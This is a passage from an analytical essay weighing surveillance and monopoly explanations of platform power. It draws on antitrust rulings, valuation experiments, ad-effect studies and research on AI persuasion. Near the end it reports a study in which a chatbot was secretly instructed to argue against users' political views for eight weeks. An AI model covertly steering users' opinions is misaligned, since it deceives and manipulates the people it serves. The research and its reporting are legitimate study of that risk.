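The advertising case concerned two Google products, a tool that publishers use to sell ad space and an exchange that connects them with advertisers. Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had forced publishers to use the tool to get full access to the exchange. Vaheesan argues that the resulting fees left less money for journalism. If so, a monopoly can harm public information by taking income from the people who produce it, regardless of how it affects what people see in their feeds.

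Brinkema nevertheless thought that breaking up the business was "neither realistic nor needed" (quoted in TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*). She ordered Google to let publishers use either product without the other and to treat rival exchanges as it treats its own. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies*, calls these rules a good first step but criticises Brinkema for discounting evidence that Google had replaced one unfair policy with another. Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reports that the Justice Department welcomed the rules but kept its right to appeal.

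Meta won the monopoly case brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Judge James Boasberg held that the FTC had to prove that Meta has a monopoly today, so the ruling leaves open whether Meta had one when it bought Instagram and WhatsApp. The FTC wanted to compare Meta only with other apps for keeping up with friends, chiefly Snapchat. Boasberg added TikTok and YouTube, which reduced Meta's share of users' time to about 30%. Even without YouTube, the share was 54%, still too low to count as a monopoly under earlier decisions.

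Boasberg relied most on an experiment by the economist John List, an expert witness for Meta. List recruited 6,000 people and paid some of them $4 for every hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram, which they reduced by about two-thirds. Among those paid to avoid Instagram, TikTok's share of the freed time was 2.7 times its previous share of their phone use, and YouTube's was 2.5 times its previous share.

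This is good evidence about where people spend a spare hour, but Doctorow is more concerned with whether they can leave. A mother may spend most of her evenings on TikTok and still need Facebook because her son's football team posts its fixtures there. The FTC made a similar argument about users who especially value their friends' posts, and Boasberg answered that the FTC had not shown that Meta gave them a significantly worse service. In any case, friends are becoming less of a reason to stay. Americans now spend only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at content from friends. Most of the rest goes to videos by strangers, which users can watch elsewhere without persuading their friends to move.

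The FTC announced its appeal on 20 January, according to Bloomberg Law's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026). MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reports that in October the agency was still pressing the appeals court to revive the case.

### Whether competition would reduce surveillance

Zuboff replies that people who see Google as another Standard Oil miss the governing power that comes with data. An oil monopoly could overcharge the public, but it couldn't observe and adjust what people did all day. In her 2019 book she also warned that breaking up the largest companies might simply create more surveillance capitalists.

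Zuboff's best example of governing power supports Doctorow's argument more than her own. Apple and Google could overrule European governments on COVID-19 apps because nearly every smartphone runs one of their operating systems. They would have had the same power if they had never collected behavioural data.

Her warning about break-ups is stronger, and the Meta trial produced good evidence for it. TikTok reached the United States in 2018 with a feed that predicts which video each user will most want to see next. As it spread, young adults cut their time on Facebook by a quarter. Meta copied TikTok's short videos, called its version Reels, and tested the effect by withholding Reels from some users. Those who had Reels spent almost 50% more time on Instagram. Between early 2023 and early 2025, the share of Instagram time that Americans spent on Reels more than tripled, while the share spent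 on friends' content fell by more than a third.

Competition thus made Meta rely more on predicting engagement and less on whom its users had chosen to follow. Platforms that sell advertising compete for people's time, so rivals could all track their users and rank content by engagement. A company that stopped would risk losing its audience to the others.

Doctorow could answer that he does not have in mind a contest among a few advertising giants. Facebook once competed on privacy by presenting itself as the private alternative to MySpace, and it tracked people more widely after its early rivals had faded. *Meta Users Press Appeals Court To Reinstate Monopoly Claims* (MediaPost, 2026) describes a related appeal by Facebook users, who allege that the company's monopoly let it take their data without paying for it. Both histories make sense if competition improves what users can see for themselves.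 People notice when strangers can read their profiles, but hardly anyone can tell how a ranking system uses the length of their pauses.

In a short blog post, *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2020) wrote of the two diagnoses, "I think it's both." He considers surveillance capitalism incompatible with a free society and tolerance of monopolies also extremely damaging. He doesn't explain how the two are connected, but Google's history suggests an answer. Clicks improved its search engine, which earned the money to pay for default placement, which brought in more clicks.

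### Evidence that would separate the two diagnoses

Google and Meta have both data and large market shares, so their wealth alone can't show which matters more. Better evidence would come from companies that have only one of the two, or that lose one and keep the other.

There are many data brokers, none of them dominant, and they still sell lists of people in financial trouble. Intrusive tracking therefore doesn't require a monopoly, though control over what the public reads may require one.

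Apple provided a test of the opposite case in 2021, when it began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and sites. Meta kept its users but lost some of its data, and estimated the cost at about $10 billion in revenue for 2022, roughly 8% of its 2021 revenue. The data clearly mattered, but Meta kept most of its revenue. The test was incomplete because Meta could still record everything people did on its own services.

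If Meta's profits came mainly from a monopoly over contact between friends, they should have fallen as its users turned to strangers' videos, where it has strong rivals. Boasberg found that Meta's projected rate of return had risen instead, and cited testimony that most of its expected revenue growth would come from making ads more relevant. This evidence favours Zuboff's explanation over Doctorow's, although Meta had an interest in giving the court an explanation other than monopoly.

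Google's new obligations in advertising could further test whether monopoly allows so much tracking. If it does, websites that gain a real choice of exchange should be able to demand less tracking. But if advertisers are paying for prediction, the rival exchanges will track people just as closely. Brinkema's order also requires Google to share real-time data with competitors in its ad auctions, which could even spread personal information further if enough of that data concerns the person about to see the ad.

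## The case for advertising-funded platforms

Zuboff and Doctorow disagree about where the companies' power comes from, but both think the public gets a bad deal. Many economists, company leaders and free-speech lawyers think the deal is good. In their view, advertisers pay for services that people value highly, and anyone who dislikes the arrangement can refuse it.

### The bargain and consent

A review of Zuboff's book in The New Atlantis defends the exchange of data for services as an ordinary trade. Google's users give it data instead of money and get a reliable search engine in return. Each side uses the other for its own ends, as the buyer and seller of a car do. Drivers who let an insurer track them in exchange for a lower premium do so by choice, and the discount rewards safe driving. Zuboff asks what other sources of revenue Google might have found. The reviewer answers that without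 advertising it would probably have gone out of business or become a worthy non-profit like Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and has had little effect on most Americans' lives. The reviewer concludes that Americans' continued use of these services shows that they accept the trade.

The insurance example works because the driver knows what the insurer records, what she gets for it and how to refuse. Consent to a platform's terms is much weaker. Few people read them, and reading them might not help, since even Facebook's engineers had lost track of where its data went. Refusing can also mean losing touch with friends. The reviewer concedes part of this, asking for shorter privacy policies and clearer ways to opt out, and mentions shoppers who don't know that apps on their phones are tracking them and so can't have agreed to it.

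Still, people can gain from an arrangement they never properly agreed to. Economists have therefore tried to measure the gain directly.

### What users would accept to give up a service

A free service has no price to show what it is worth, so researchers offer people money to stop using it. In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) asked a representative sample of American Facebook users whether they would give it up for a month in exchange for a single offer between $1 and $1,000. So that the choices had real consequences, the researchers carried out the choice of one respondent in 200, paying only after they had checked that the person stayed off Facebook. The median user wanted about $48 in 2016 and $38 in 2017. Both estimates are imprecise (the first could plausibly be from $32 to $72), so the fall may be due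 to chance.

The same study also made hypothetical offers to much larger samples. From 8,074 answers, it estimated that the median American internet user would want $17,530 to go without all search engines for a year. The figure was $8,414 for email and $322 for all social media. Because no money was at stake, these amounts are rough at best. Facebook users in the paid experiment wanted $38 to give up the site for a month, or about $450 over a year at that rate, which is more than the estimate for all social media. The samples differed, but the mismatch is a good reason to trust the ranking of the services more than the amounts.

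In *The Digital Welfare of Nations*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023) offered 39,717 Facebook users in 13 countries real money to give up Facebook. The median user wanted $31 a month, 81% refused $5, and 24% refused $100. The researchers combined these answers with people's rankings of ten popular services and estimated that the services were worth $2.52 trillion a year to users, about 6% of the countries' combined GDP.

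Users don't seem to mind the advertisements much either. Since 2013, Facebook has kept ads out of the main feed for a random 0.5% of its users. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) compared these users with those who see ads, in a sample of 53,083 people. The median user without ads wanted $31.95 to give up Facebook for a month, and the median user with ads wanted $31.04. The study would probably have detected a true difference of more than $3.18, so the ads either bother people little or are useful enough to make up for the annoyance.

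Four of the seven researchers on that last study work at Meta, but the random assignment makes the comparison hard to fault. The study's main limit is that the experiment removed only the ads, so both groups still used a Facebook designed to serve an advertising business. It therefore provides little evidence about data collection or engagement ranking, which Zuboff objects to far more than the ads.

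### The collective trap

All these experiments ask what one person would want for leaving while everyone else stays. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, showed why the answer can mislead. They asked more than 1,000 American college students to value four weeks of TikTok or Instagram under three conditions. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, give these averages for students who used the platforms:

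| What happens for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student leaves and the others stay | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The student leaves, and the researchers pay others to leave too | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participating students leave, including this one | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The first row is the standard measure, and by that measure about 90% of users benefit. The amount in the second row is lower because a platform is less useful with fewer people on it. The third row measures how much users value the platform's existence, and the average user would pay to be rid of it.

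The first and third answers are consistent. If a campus without TikTok counts as zero, the average user is at minus $24 when she and others use TikTok, and would be at minus $79 if she were the only one to leave, so she stays. The standard measure records the $55 difference as a gain, but it is the loss she avoids by not leaving alone. For Instagram, the corresponding figures are minus $6 for staying and minus $53 for leaving alone.

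In this trap, other people's use of a platform makes life worse for anyone who stays away, whereas in the lock-in Doctorow describes, people would like to move together to a better network. Among students who didn't use TikTok, 83% would pay something to have it gone from campus, as would 56% of those who didn't use Instagram. Among users who wished a platform away, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out, which 76% gave for Instagram and 40% for TikTok. Only 5% of the students wanted a world without map apps, so they were not just expressing a dislike of phones or technology companies.

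The study has weaknesses. By the money measure, 60% of TikTok users would be better off without it, but only 33% said they would prefer a world where it didn't exist. For Instagram, the shares were 46% and 57%. The money questions also depended on a mass shutdown that might never happen. In an earlier version of the paper, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) report telling students that the shutdown would go ahead if two-thirds of their university signed up, and participants put the chance of this at about 45% for Instagram. College students may fear missing out more than older people do. Some of the researchers have also founded Nomo, a company that organises group breaks from social media, so they too have an interest in the result.

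Even so, the study undermines the inference from use to benefit, which economists call revealed preference, much more for social media than for search or maps, where one person's use hardly harms someone who abstains. Google's defenders can still cite the large sums people would want for giving up search, but Meta's need to show how much of the $31 reflects the value of Facebook and how much is compensation for being left out.

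### Ranking and users' own choices

The second argument for the platforms is that ranking gives people what they want. A newest-first feed favours whoever posts most. Suppose a woman follows ten news pages that each post 50 times a day, and her friends post 29 times a day between them. If she reads 50 posts, spread evenly through the day, she will see about three from her friends. A system that records how long she spends on each post can put her sister's photographs first because she lingers over them. Her behaviour may also be a better guide to what she wants than a settings page she would never fill in.

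That is a good case for ranking, but a platform could also solve her problem by putting friends first, which doesn't require predicting her engagement.

Engagement also measures only what users choose in the moment. A user may want one more video at midnight and wish in the morning that the app had let her go to bed. Both wishes are hers, but engagement data capture only the first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that their valuations might partly reflect "digital addiction" and other errors of judgement. They also found that the third of users who spent the most time on Facebook spent about 13 times as long there as the lightest third but valued it only about twice as much. This doesn't prove addiction, because most pleasures diminish with quantity. But a company paid for each ad it shows may earn 13 times as much from a heavy user as from a light one, while the heavy user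 gets only twice the benefit.

Defenders can fairly ask who should decide which of the woman's wishes counts. A platform that hid the videos she clicks on because it thought she ought to want something better would also be shaping her behaviour. The least presumptuous approach is to ask her in advance. The later section "How far ranked feeds change what people see and believe" covers surveys that did something similar.

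### Poorer users and small firms

Mark Zuckerberg has long argued that a service meant for everyone must be affordable to everyone, and that advertising makes this possible. The 13-country study supports his argument. The median value users placed on Facebook ranged from $57 a month in Norway to $11 in Romania, so a uniform fee of $11 would cost half of Romanian users more than they think the service is worth. Within countries, people in poorer areas valued Facebook about as much as people in richer ones, so it was worth more to them as a share of income.

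People still pay for free platforms indirectly, because advertisers recover part of their spending through the prices of their goods, which poorer people also buy. Broadcast television was also free to viewers and funded by advertising, but it did not keep a file on each viewer. A platform that showed ads without tracking its users would earn less, and how much less depends on how much more effective tracking makes ads.

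Tracking matters most to firms with unusual products. For example, one adult in 10,000 might want a left-handed violin. If a workshop that makes them pays one cent each time its ad is shown, reaching one likely buyer costs $100. If a platform can find an audience in which one person in 200 is interested, the cost falls to $2, and a business that could never have afforded television ads can survive.

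Some evidence besides the arithmetic supports this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite Deisenroth and colleagues (2024), who found that when digital advertising in the United States became less effective, markets grew more concentrated and prices rose. Daniel Deisenroth works at Meta, but the finding is what one would expect if new firms need targeted ads more than famous brands do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite Bronnenberg, Dubé and Joo (2022), who suggest that digital ads may have helped small craft brewers expand.

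A violin maker and her customers both gain when targeted advertising brings them together, unlike two pizzerias that pay Facebook to compete for the same diners. But the same precise targeting also helps anyone else who pays for it, including the swindlers Doctorow describes.

### Editorial judgement and the Supreme Court

American law protects a newspaper editor's choice of articles as speech, and free-speech lawyers argue that a platform does the same thing when it decides what to show. This argument would hold even if platforms did their users no good.

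The leading case began in 2021, when Florida and Texas passed laws to stop large platforms from suppressing posts, especially conservative ones. The Texas law barred them from removing or demoting a post because of its viewpoint. Texas's lawyer said a platform could delete all posts about Al-Qaeda, but could not delete only those that praised it. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook and YouTube, challenged both laws.

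In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), all nine Supreme Court justices sent the cases back to the lower courts, which had not examined everything the laws covered. Five also held that Texas was unlikely to succeed in applying its law to Facebook's News Feed or YouTube's homepage. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that a platform combines other people's posts into an "expressive product" of its own, as newspaper editors and parade organisers do, even if it accepts nearly all of them. A state may not override a platform's choices about posts to achieve "its own vision of ideological balance". It may still enforce competition law to give the public access to more sources, so the ruling allows Doctorow's preferred remedy.

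The judgment also bears on Zuboff's claim of radical indifference, because the platforms would have had a weaker case if they had not cared what they showed. Kagan relied on their written standards, which disfavour hate speech and false claims about vaccines, and noted that Facebook had removed more than 25 million pieces of hate speech in one quarter of 2021.

The majority left open how the law applies to such a company, saying in a footnote that it was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online" and apply no standards of their own. Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that the law might treat an algorithm differently if it just shows each user whatever it calculates the user will like.

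### Lower courts since *Moody*

State governments quickly based lawsuits on that footnote. Illinois and thirteen other states sued TikTok in October 2024 over features that they say harm young users. *TikTok After Moody*, a note by Zhao, a Harvard law student, describes the Illinois complaint, which alleges that TikTok's system learns only from how people interact with videos and ignores what the videos are about. This allegation is close to what Zuboff calls radical indifference.

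At least ten attorneys general have defeated TikTok's motions to dismiss such cases. A New York judge reasoned that the state was challenging "the editorial choices of the user" and not TikTok's own. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal court in California likewise saw no apparent message in a feed based only on a user's past activity. But judges assume a state's allegations are true when they rule on a motion to dismiss. They have accepted that an algorithm that responds only to users' activity may lack protection, but a trial would have to establish that TikTok's works that way.

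Several scholars doubt that this exception covers much. Zhao cites Evelyn Douek and Genevieve Lakier, who think the number of algorithms that would qualify is "probably close to nil", because every platform moderates content. Jack Balkin adds that an algorithm maximises engagement because people programmed it to. Zhao replies that if "relevance" counts as a message, a newest-first list would count as one too if its owner claimed to find it relevant. Balkin is right that someone chose the goal, but few people would say a supermarket manager expresses an opinion by choosing to put sweets by the till.

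Other courts have avoided the question by treating features such as endless scrolling as product design, which can do harm regardless of what the videos contain. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for defective design in a case brought by a woman who said the platforms had damaged her mental health when she was a child. In June, the judge refused to grant a new trial.

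Winning protection as editors may also expose the platforms to liability for what they recommend. Section 230, a law from 1996, generally protects them from liability for what other people post, but not for their own speech. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court reasoned that if a platform's recommendations are its own speech under *Moody*, Section 230 does not cover them. Calvert (2026), in *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230*, calls this a mistake, because arranging other people's posts doesn't make each post the platform's own speech. But two judges on another appeals court argued in April 2026 for narrowing Section 230's protection.

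The arguments from user choice and from editorial judgement therefore conflict. A company weakens its claim to be an editor when it says its feed only reflects what users want, and if it does claim to be an editor, it has to take responsibility for what it chose.

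## How far targeted messages change behaviour

Zuboff argues that companies learned to predict what people will do and are now learning to change it. But a company can make a lot of money by predicting behaviour even if it has little ability to change it.

Suppose 1,000 people see an ad for boots and 50 of them buy a pair, but 45 of those buyers would have bought boots anyway. The ad caused only five sales, so the 5% purchase rate overstates its effect. An ad's lift is the change it causes, measured by comparing people who saw it with similar people who didn't. Here the lift is 0.5 percentage points, or about 11% more sales than without the ad. If the advertiser pays $4 for every buyer who saw the ad, it spends $200, or $40 for each extra sale.

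Then the platform obtains better data and picks out 1,000 people who are more interested in boots. Now 90 of them buy, but 87 would have done so without the ad. The purchase rate has risen to 9%, while the lift has fallen to 0.3 percentage points. The ad has become less useful even though the platform is better at predicting who will buy. An auction that ranks ads by predicted purchases, like the one in the first section, rewards the platform for the purchase rate rather than the lift.

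### What advertisements cause people to buy

Nobody can observe what a buyer would have done without the ad, so measuring an ad's effect properly requires an experiment that withholds it from a random part of the audience. Even these experiments can give imprecise results. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 experiments with large American retailers and brokerages, which had spent $2.8 million on the ads. The typical estimate of an advertiser's return had a margin of error more than 100 percentage points wide. An advertiser might learn only that its return was between a 50% loss and a 50% gain.

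The trouble is that purchases vary so much. In an earlier draft, Lewis and Rao describe a typical retail campaign that costs 14 cents per person. If the retailer keeps half of each sale as profit, it needs 35 cents of extra sales per person to earn a 25% return. Average sales are $7 per person, but most people buy nothing and a few buy a lot, so the standard deviation is $75. The strength of the evidence is

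t = (extra sales per person ÷ standard deviation) × √(N ÷ 2)

where N is the number of people in each group, and a t above about 1.65 counts as evidence that the ad did something. With a million people in each group, t should come out at about 3.3, which is clear enough. With 100,000 in each it should be about 1.04, and the experiment would miss the effect of this healthy campaign about three times in four.

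Advertisers that skip the experiment face a worse problem. Suppose an ad costs half a cent to show and a sale brings $30 in profit, so the ad pays for itself if it wins over one viewer in 6,000. If 1% of the public would buy the product anyway, and the platform picks people who are a tenth likelier than that to buy, their rate is 1.1% before they see anything. That gap is one person in 1,000, six times the effect the ad needs to have. An advertiser that simply compares people who saw the ad with people who didn't will think it seven times as effective as it is. (Lewis and Rao's draft puts the ratio at 600 rather than six, but that requires a gap of ten percentage points, which is not modest targeting.)

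eBay's experiments on its own search advertising are the best-known test of this. Someone who types "eBay" into Google is already on her way there, and an ad above the ordinary link can collect her click without having caused the visit. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, cite the study that resulted, by Blake and colleagues (2015), as evidence that companies relying on other methods can badly misjudge how much to spend on search ads.

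Their own study covers 663 experiments that advertisers ran on Facebook in the United States between November 2019 and March 2020, typically with about seven million people each. The researchers knew the true lift from the experiments. They tried to estimate it without the control groups, using statistical methods and more than 5,000 facts about each user.

| Outcome | Median lift in the experiments | Estimate by a newer method | Estimate by an older method |
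|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a shopping cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Facebook ads change behaviour, but they affect what people look at much more than what they buy. If 100 people would have made a purchase without seeing an ad, an ad with the median effect raises that number to 105. The advertisers in the sample had chosen to run experiments, so others may get different results.

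The errors in the last two columns also matter to Zuboff's theory. Without experiments, even more than 5,000 facts about each user, more than most advertisers could ever see, were not enough to work out who would have bought anyway. Of Hal Varian's four uses of data, continuous experiments therefore come closest to the power Zuboff describes, as she suspected, and a large file on each person is a poor substitute for them.

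The results also give some support to Doctorow's suspicion that advertisers don't know what they are buying. Lewis and Rao observed that similar firms in the same industry spend vastly different amounts on advertising, as one would expect if few could measure their returns. But advertising can be worth paying for even when its effect is hard to measure, and the campaign in their example was profitable.

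### What tracking data adds

A better test of Zuboff's claim compares the same ads with and without behavioural data. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison for more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram. Meta normally used records of purchases on the advertisers' own sites to find people likely to buy. For a small share of the traffic, the researchers had it look instead for people likely to click, which it can predict using data from its own services. Under both systems, they withheld ads from some users at random so they could measure how many additional customers the ads brought in.

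The median cost of winning an extra customer was $38.16 with the tracking data and would be $49.93 without it, a rise of 31%. At those rates, $1,000 buys about 26 extra customers with the data and 20 without. Tracking across other companies' sites clearly helps, but on these figures the ads keep about three-quarters of their effect without it. Meta still had everything it knew from its own services, so the experiment is weak evidence about the value of behavioural data as a whole. In a 2023 presentation of the work, Wernerfelt and colleagues also warned that ad prices and targeting technology would adjust if every advertiser lost the data at once.

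Apple's tracking prompt came closer to that situation. When an iPhone user refuses tracking, Meta loses data about her purchases and the feedback its system uses to learn which ads work. *Privacy Regulation and Targeted Advertising* (Aridor and Che, 2024) followed 2,442 advertisers, mostly small online sellers, from before the prompt's introduction in April 2021 until October 2022. The click rate of ads designed to produce purchases fell 37% relative to that of ads designed only to produce clicks. Compared with its own earlier level, the purchase ads' click rate fell only 7.7%, so the 37% figure depends on the click ads being a fair comparison.

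The published version of the study, *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms*, estimates that firms that had depended heavily on Meta lost between 8% and 40% of their revenue relative to less dependent firms. Small firms bore most of the loss, as in the Meta experiment. Some of the customers these firms lost may have bought from the less dependent firms instead, which would make the revenue gap larger than any fall in total buying.

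Together these studies show that tracking data helps ads cause purchases, not just helps platforms claim credit for them. Most of the gain seems to come from reaching the right person, which Doctorow calls segmenting, rather than from overcoming anyone's resistance. Wernerfelt and colleagues found that ads using the tracking data also won more long-term customers per dollar, which would be surprising if the ads mainly tricked people into purchases they regretted. Meta now also uses people's activity on other companies' sites and apps to choose posts for their feeds and to inform its AI's answers, according to eMarketer's *Meta expands use of off-site data to personalize feeds*.

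### Personality and Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica promised to change how people voted, which goes further than finding likely buyers. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* recounts that in 2016 its chief executive, Alexander Nix, advertised the company's success at moving voters from one candidate to another by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities. The company inferred these from personal data and online behaviour.

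Some research supported the first half of that promise. The psychologists David Stillwell and Michal Kosinski had studied personality at Cambridge University using data from a Facebook app, and they and others showed that people's "likes" reveal a good deal about them. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* cites a finding that a computer can use 300 of a person's likes to judge their personality more accurately than their spouse can.

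In 2017 Sandra Matz and colleagues reported a field experiment on Facebook involving more than 3.5 million people. They matched ads to users' predicted extraversion or openness to experience. *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* describes the matched ads as more persuasive, based on what people bought. Dean Eckles and colleagues replied that Facebook's delivery system prevented a fair comparison. Because the system selects people likely to respond, it may show each version of an ad to different people, so a difference in sales may come from who saw the ads rather than how well the wording suited them.

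Imperfect predictions also shrink the benefit. Suppose a message that suits a person's character persuades three people in 100, and one that doesn't suit it persuades one in 100. A campaign that sends the two messages at random persuades two in 100. If it guesses people's characters correctly 60% of the time, it persuades 2.2 in 100 (0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1). That gain of 0.2 is only a fifth of the gain from perfect knowledge.

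Later studies outside Facebook's advertising system still found that matching messages to people makes them more persuasive. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages to fit people's psychological profiles. Across studies with 1,788 participants in total, these messages were more influential than untailored ones. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested pop-up warnings on political ads tailored to personality. The tailored ads kept an advantage even when people had been warned. This is a problem for Zuboff, who judges whether influence is acceptable partly by whether people are aware of it. If awareness protects people so little, requiring companies to disclose their targeting would do less than her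 argument suggests.

The British parliamentary committee that investigated Cambridge Analytica concluded that relentless targeting of people's fears and prejudices was "more invasive than obviously false information" and contributed to a democratic crisis. One can accept this judgement about how the company treated people without believing that the targeting worked. Nix's boasts, like Facebook's document about anxious young Australians, were a sales pitch and do not measure how many votes he changed.

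### Removing political advertisements

Most experiments on political advertising test particular ads, but *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) tested all the political ads in people's feeds at once. The team studied 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, and removed all political ads from the feeds of a randomly chosen group for the last six weeks of the 2020 American election campaign. For another group on Facebook, they removed only "list-targeted" ads, which reach people through data the advertiser supplies, such as lists of supporters or of visitors to its website. Meta's staff took part in the research, but the company could not block publication of any result.

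Users who kept the ads saw an average of 23 a week on Facebook. The researchers found no detectable effect of removing them on turnout, votes, opinions of Donald Trump, political knowledge, polarisation or trust in the election. Removing only the list-targeted ads made no clear difference either. (Users in that group reported voting slightly more for Trump, but those who lost all political ads did not, and the researchers consider the first result a likely fluke.)

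One reason is that most of the ads weren't meant to change anyone's mind. By one classification, 46% of presidential ads on Facebook asked for donations and only 26% were meant to persuade. Although campaigns had the data to look for undecided voters, they showed most of the ads to their own supporters.

The experiment also bears on Zuboff's account of 2016, when the Trump campaign marked millions of Black voters for "deterrence". Allcott and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects on Black or Hispanic users and on other users. The 2020 ads may have had different aims, so this result does not settle what happened in 2016, but it does not support the idea that such ads can easily keep people from voting.

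An effect too small to detect in this experiment could still be worth paying for. The results rule out more than about 30 net votes per $1,000 of presidential advertising, while an estimate for television ads is about six. Facebook ads could therefore win as many votes per dollar as television ads, or more, and still have no detectable effect in this experiment. It is also hard to change minds in the final weeks of a bitter presidential race, and ads may do more in earlier months or in elections that voters know less about.

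Tailoring messages may help with some subjects and not others. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Ben Tappin and colleagues that compared messages chosen to suit the recipient with messages chosen at random. Both kinds changed opinions on a universal basic income, but only the tailored messages had a clear effect on opinions about an immigration policy.

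### Chatbots, arguments and personal data

Unlike earlier advertisements, a chatbot can answer a person's objections as she raises them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested how much this persuades people, and why. They had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues, and asked them to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The strongest model moved people by nearly 12 points on average compared with a control group. For one of the models, more than a third of the effect remained a month later.

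The researchers varied the models and their instructions, so their results show how much each change added.

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal data about the user | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling it to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Picking the replies that a second model predicts will persuade best (open-source models) | 2.32 |
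| Having GPT-4o hold a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.94 |

Personal data added less than anything else in the table, and less than one point with every method tried. Telling the model to argue from evidence added about five times as much. People seemed to be persuaded by the number of checkable claims, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

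These results count against the idea that persuasion depends on a secret file on each citizen. But the files tested here held only the person's starting opinion, their reasons for it and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and party, rather than years of clicks and movements. People also reveal a lot about themselves while they argue, so a profile gathered in advance may be less necessary. In that case, the conversation itself would be the valuable behavioural data.

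Other studies make personal data look more important. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) calls the findings conflicting and mentions an experiment in which a personalised version of GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents. This doesn't show that the personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive, because it might also have beaten them without the data. Isolating the effect of the data requires comparing the same AI with and without it, and the largest study to do this found an effect of less than half a point.

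Zuboff thinks those who hold instrumentarian power care about what people do, not what they believe. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, provide some of the best evidence that actions and beliefs can diverge. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, a conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second. A signature counted only if the participant entered a name and email address on a separate website.

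The chatbot versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most petition signatures. Arguing from information was among the best ways to change minds but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign. The chatbots increased signing mainly among people who already supported the cause. This fits Zuboff's picture of power that changes conduct without changing belief better than most of the advertising evidence does. However, signing a petition is a small act, and the researchers paid participants to have the conversation.

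Velez and colleagues studied persuasion by a chatbot that people were using for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with web search and the other usual features, recruited 3,160 American voters, and gave them a month to get used to it. Then, for eight weeks in the summer of 2026, some users had a version with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Others used an ordinary version and, at the end, had one conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

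The open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, and the eight weeks of covert argument moved them by 0.034. For a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, these effects were equivalent to increases in support of 21 percentage points and one point, and the one-point shift could easily have been chance. The covert chatbot had few opportunities to bring up a basic income. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage such conversations, four in ten of its users never had one that mentioned the policy. Those who did hear the arguments moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations, and people with more such conversations were no more persuaded.

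These users were also slightly more likely than people who had the ordinary version to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it, although their use during the study did not measurably fall. The researchers conclude that it may be difficult to persuade users without detection just by changing a chatbot's instructions. A determined company could also retrain the model to persuade or feed it slanted sources, and a company whose users have no alternative would have less to fear from their suspicion.

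### Small effects on large audiences

Zuboff's argument depends on companies being able to shape behaviour on a large scale without people noticing. The experiments support a weaker version of this premise than the one she usually defends. None of them showed anything like control over a particular person. Even the successful petition chatbots did not change what most people did, and the covert political chatbot, which comes closest to hidden tuning, had almost no effect.

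A company can, however, change how many people buy or vote without controlling any one of them. If a message changes what one person in 1,000 does and reaches 100 million people, it changes the behaviour of 100,000. The advertiser doesn't need to know who they are and usually can't find out, just as nobody could identify the five people who bought boots because of the ad. This makes it difficult to say whose right to the future tense the company has violated, but 100,000 purchases or votes still matter. The platform also has a motive to get better at influence, since even a slightly larger lift makes an ad worth more to an advertiser who measures it.

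In elections, competition usually limits the impact of such small effects, because both parties buy ads that partly cancel out. But if the owner of a platform or chatbot favoured one side, the other side would not have equal access to the same system. The 2020 experiment can't measure that risk, because it removed campaign ads but left Facebook's own choice of posts in place.

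## How far ranked feeds change what people see and believe

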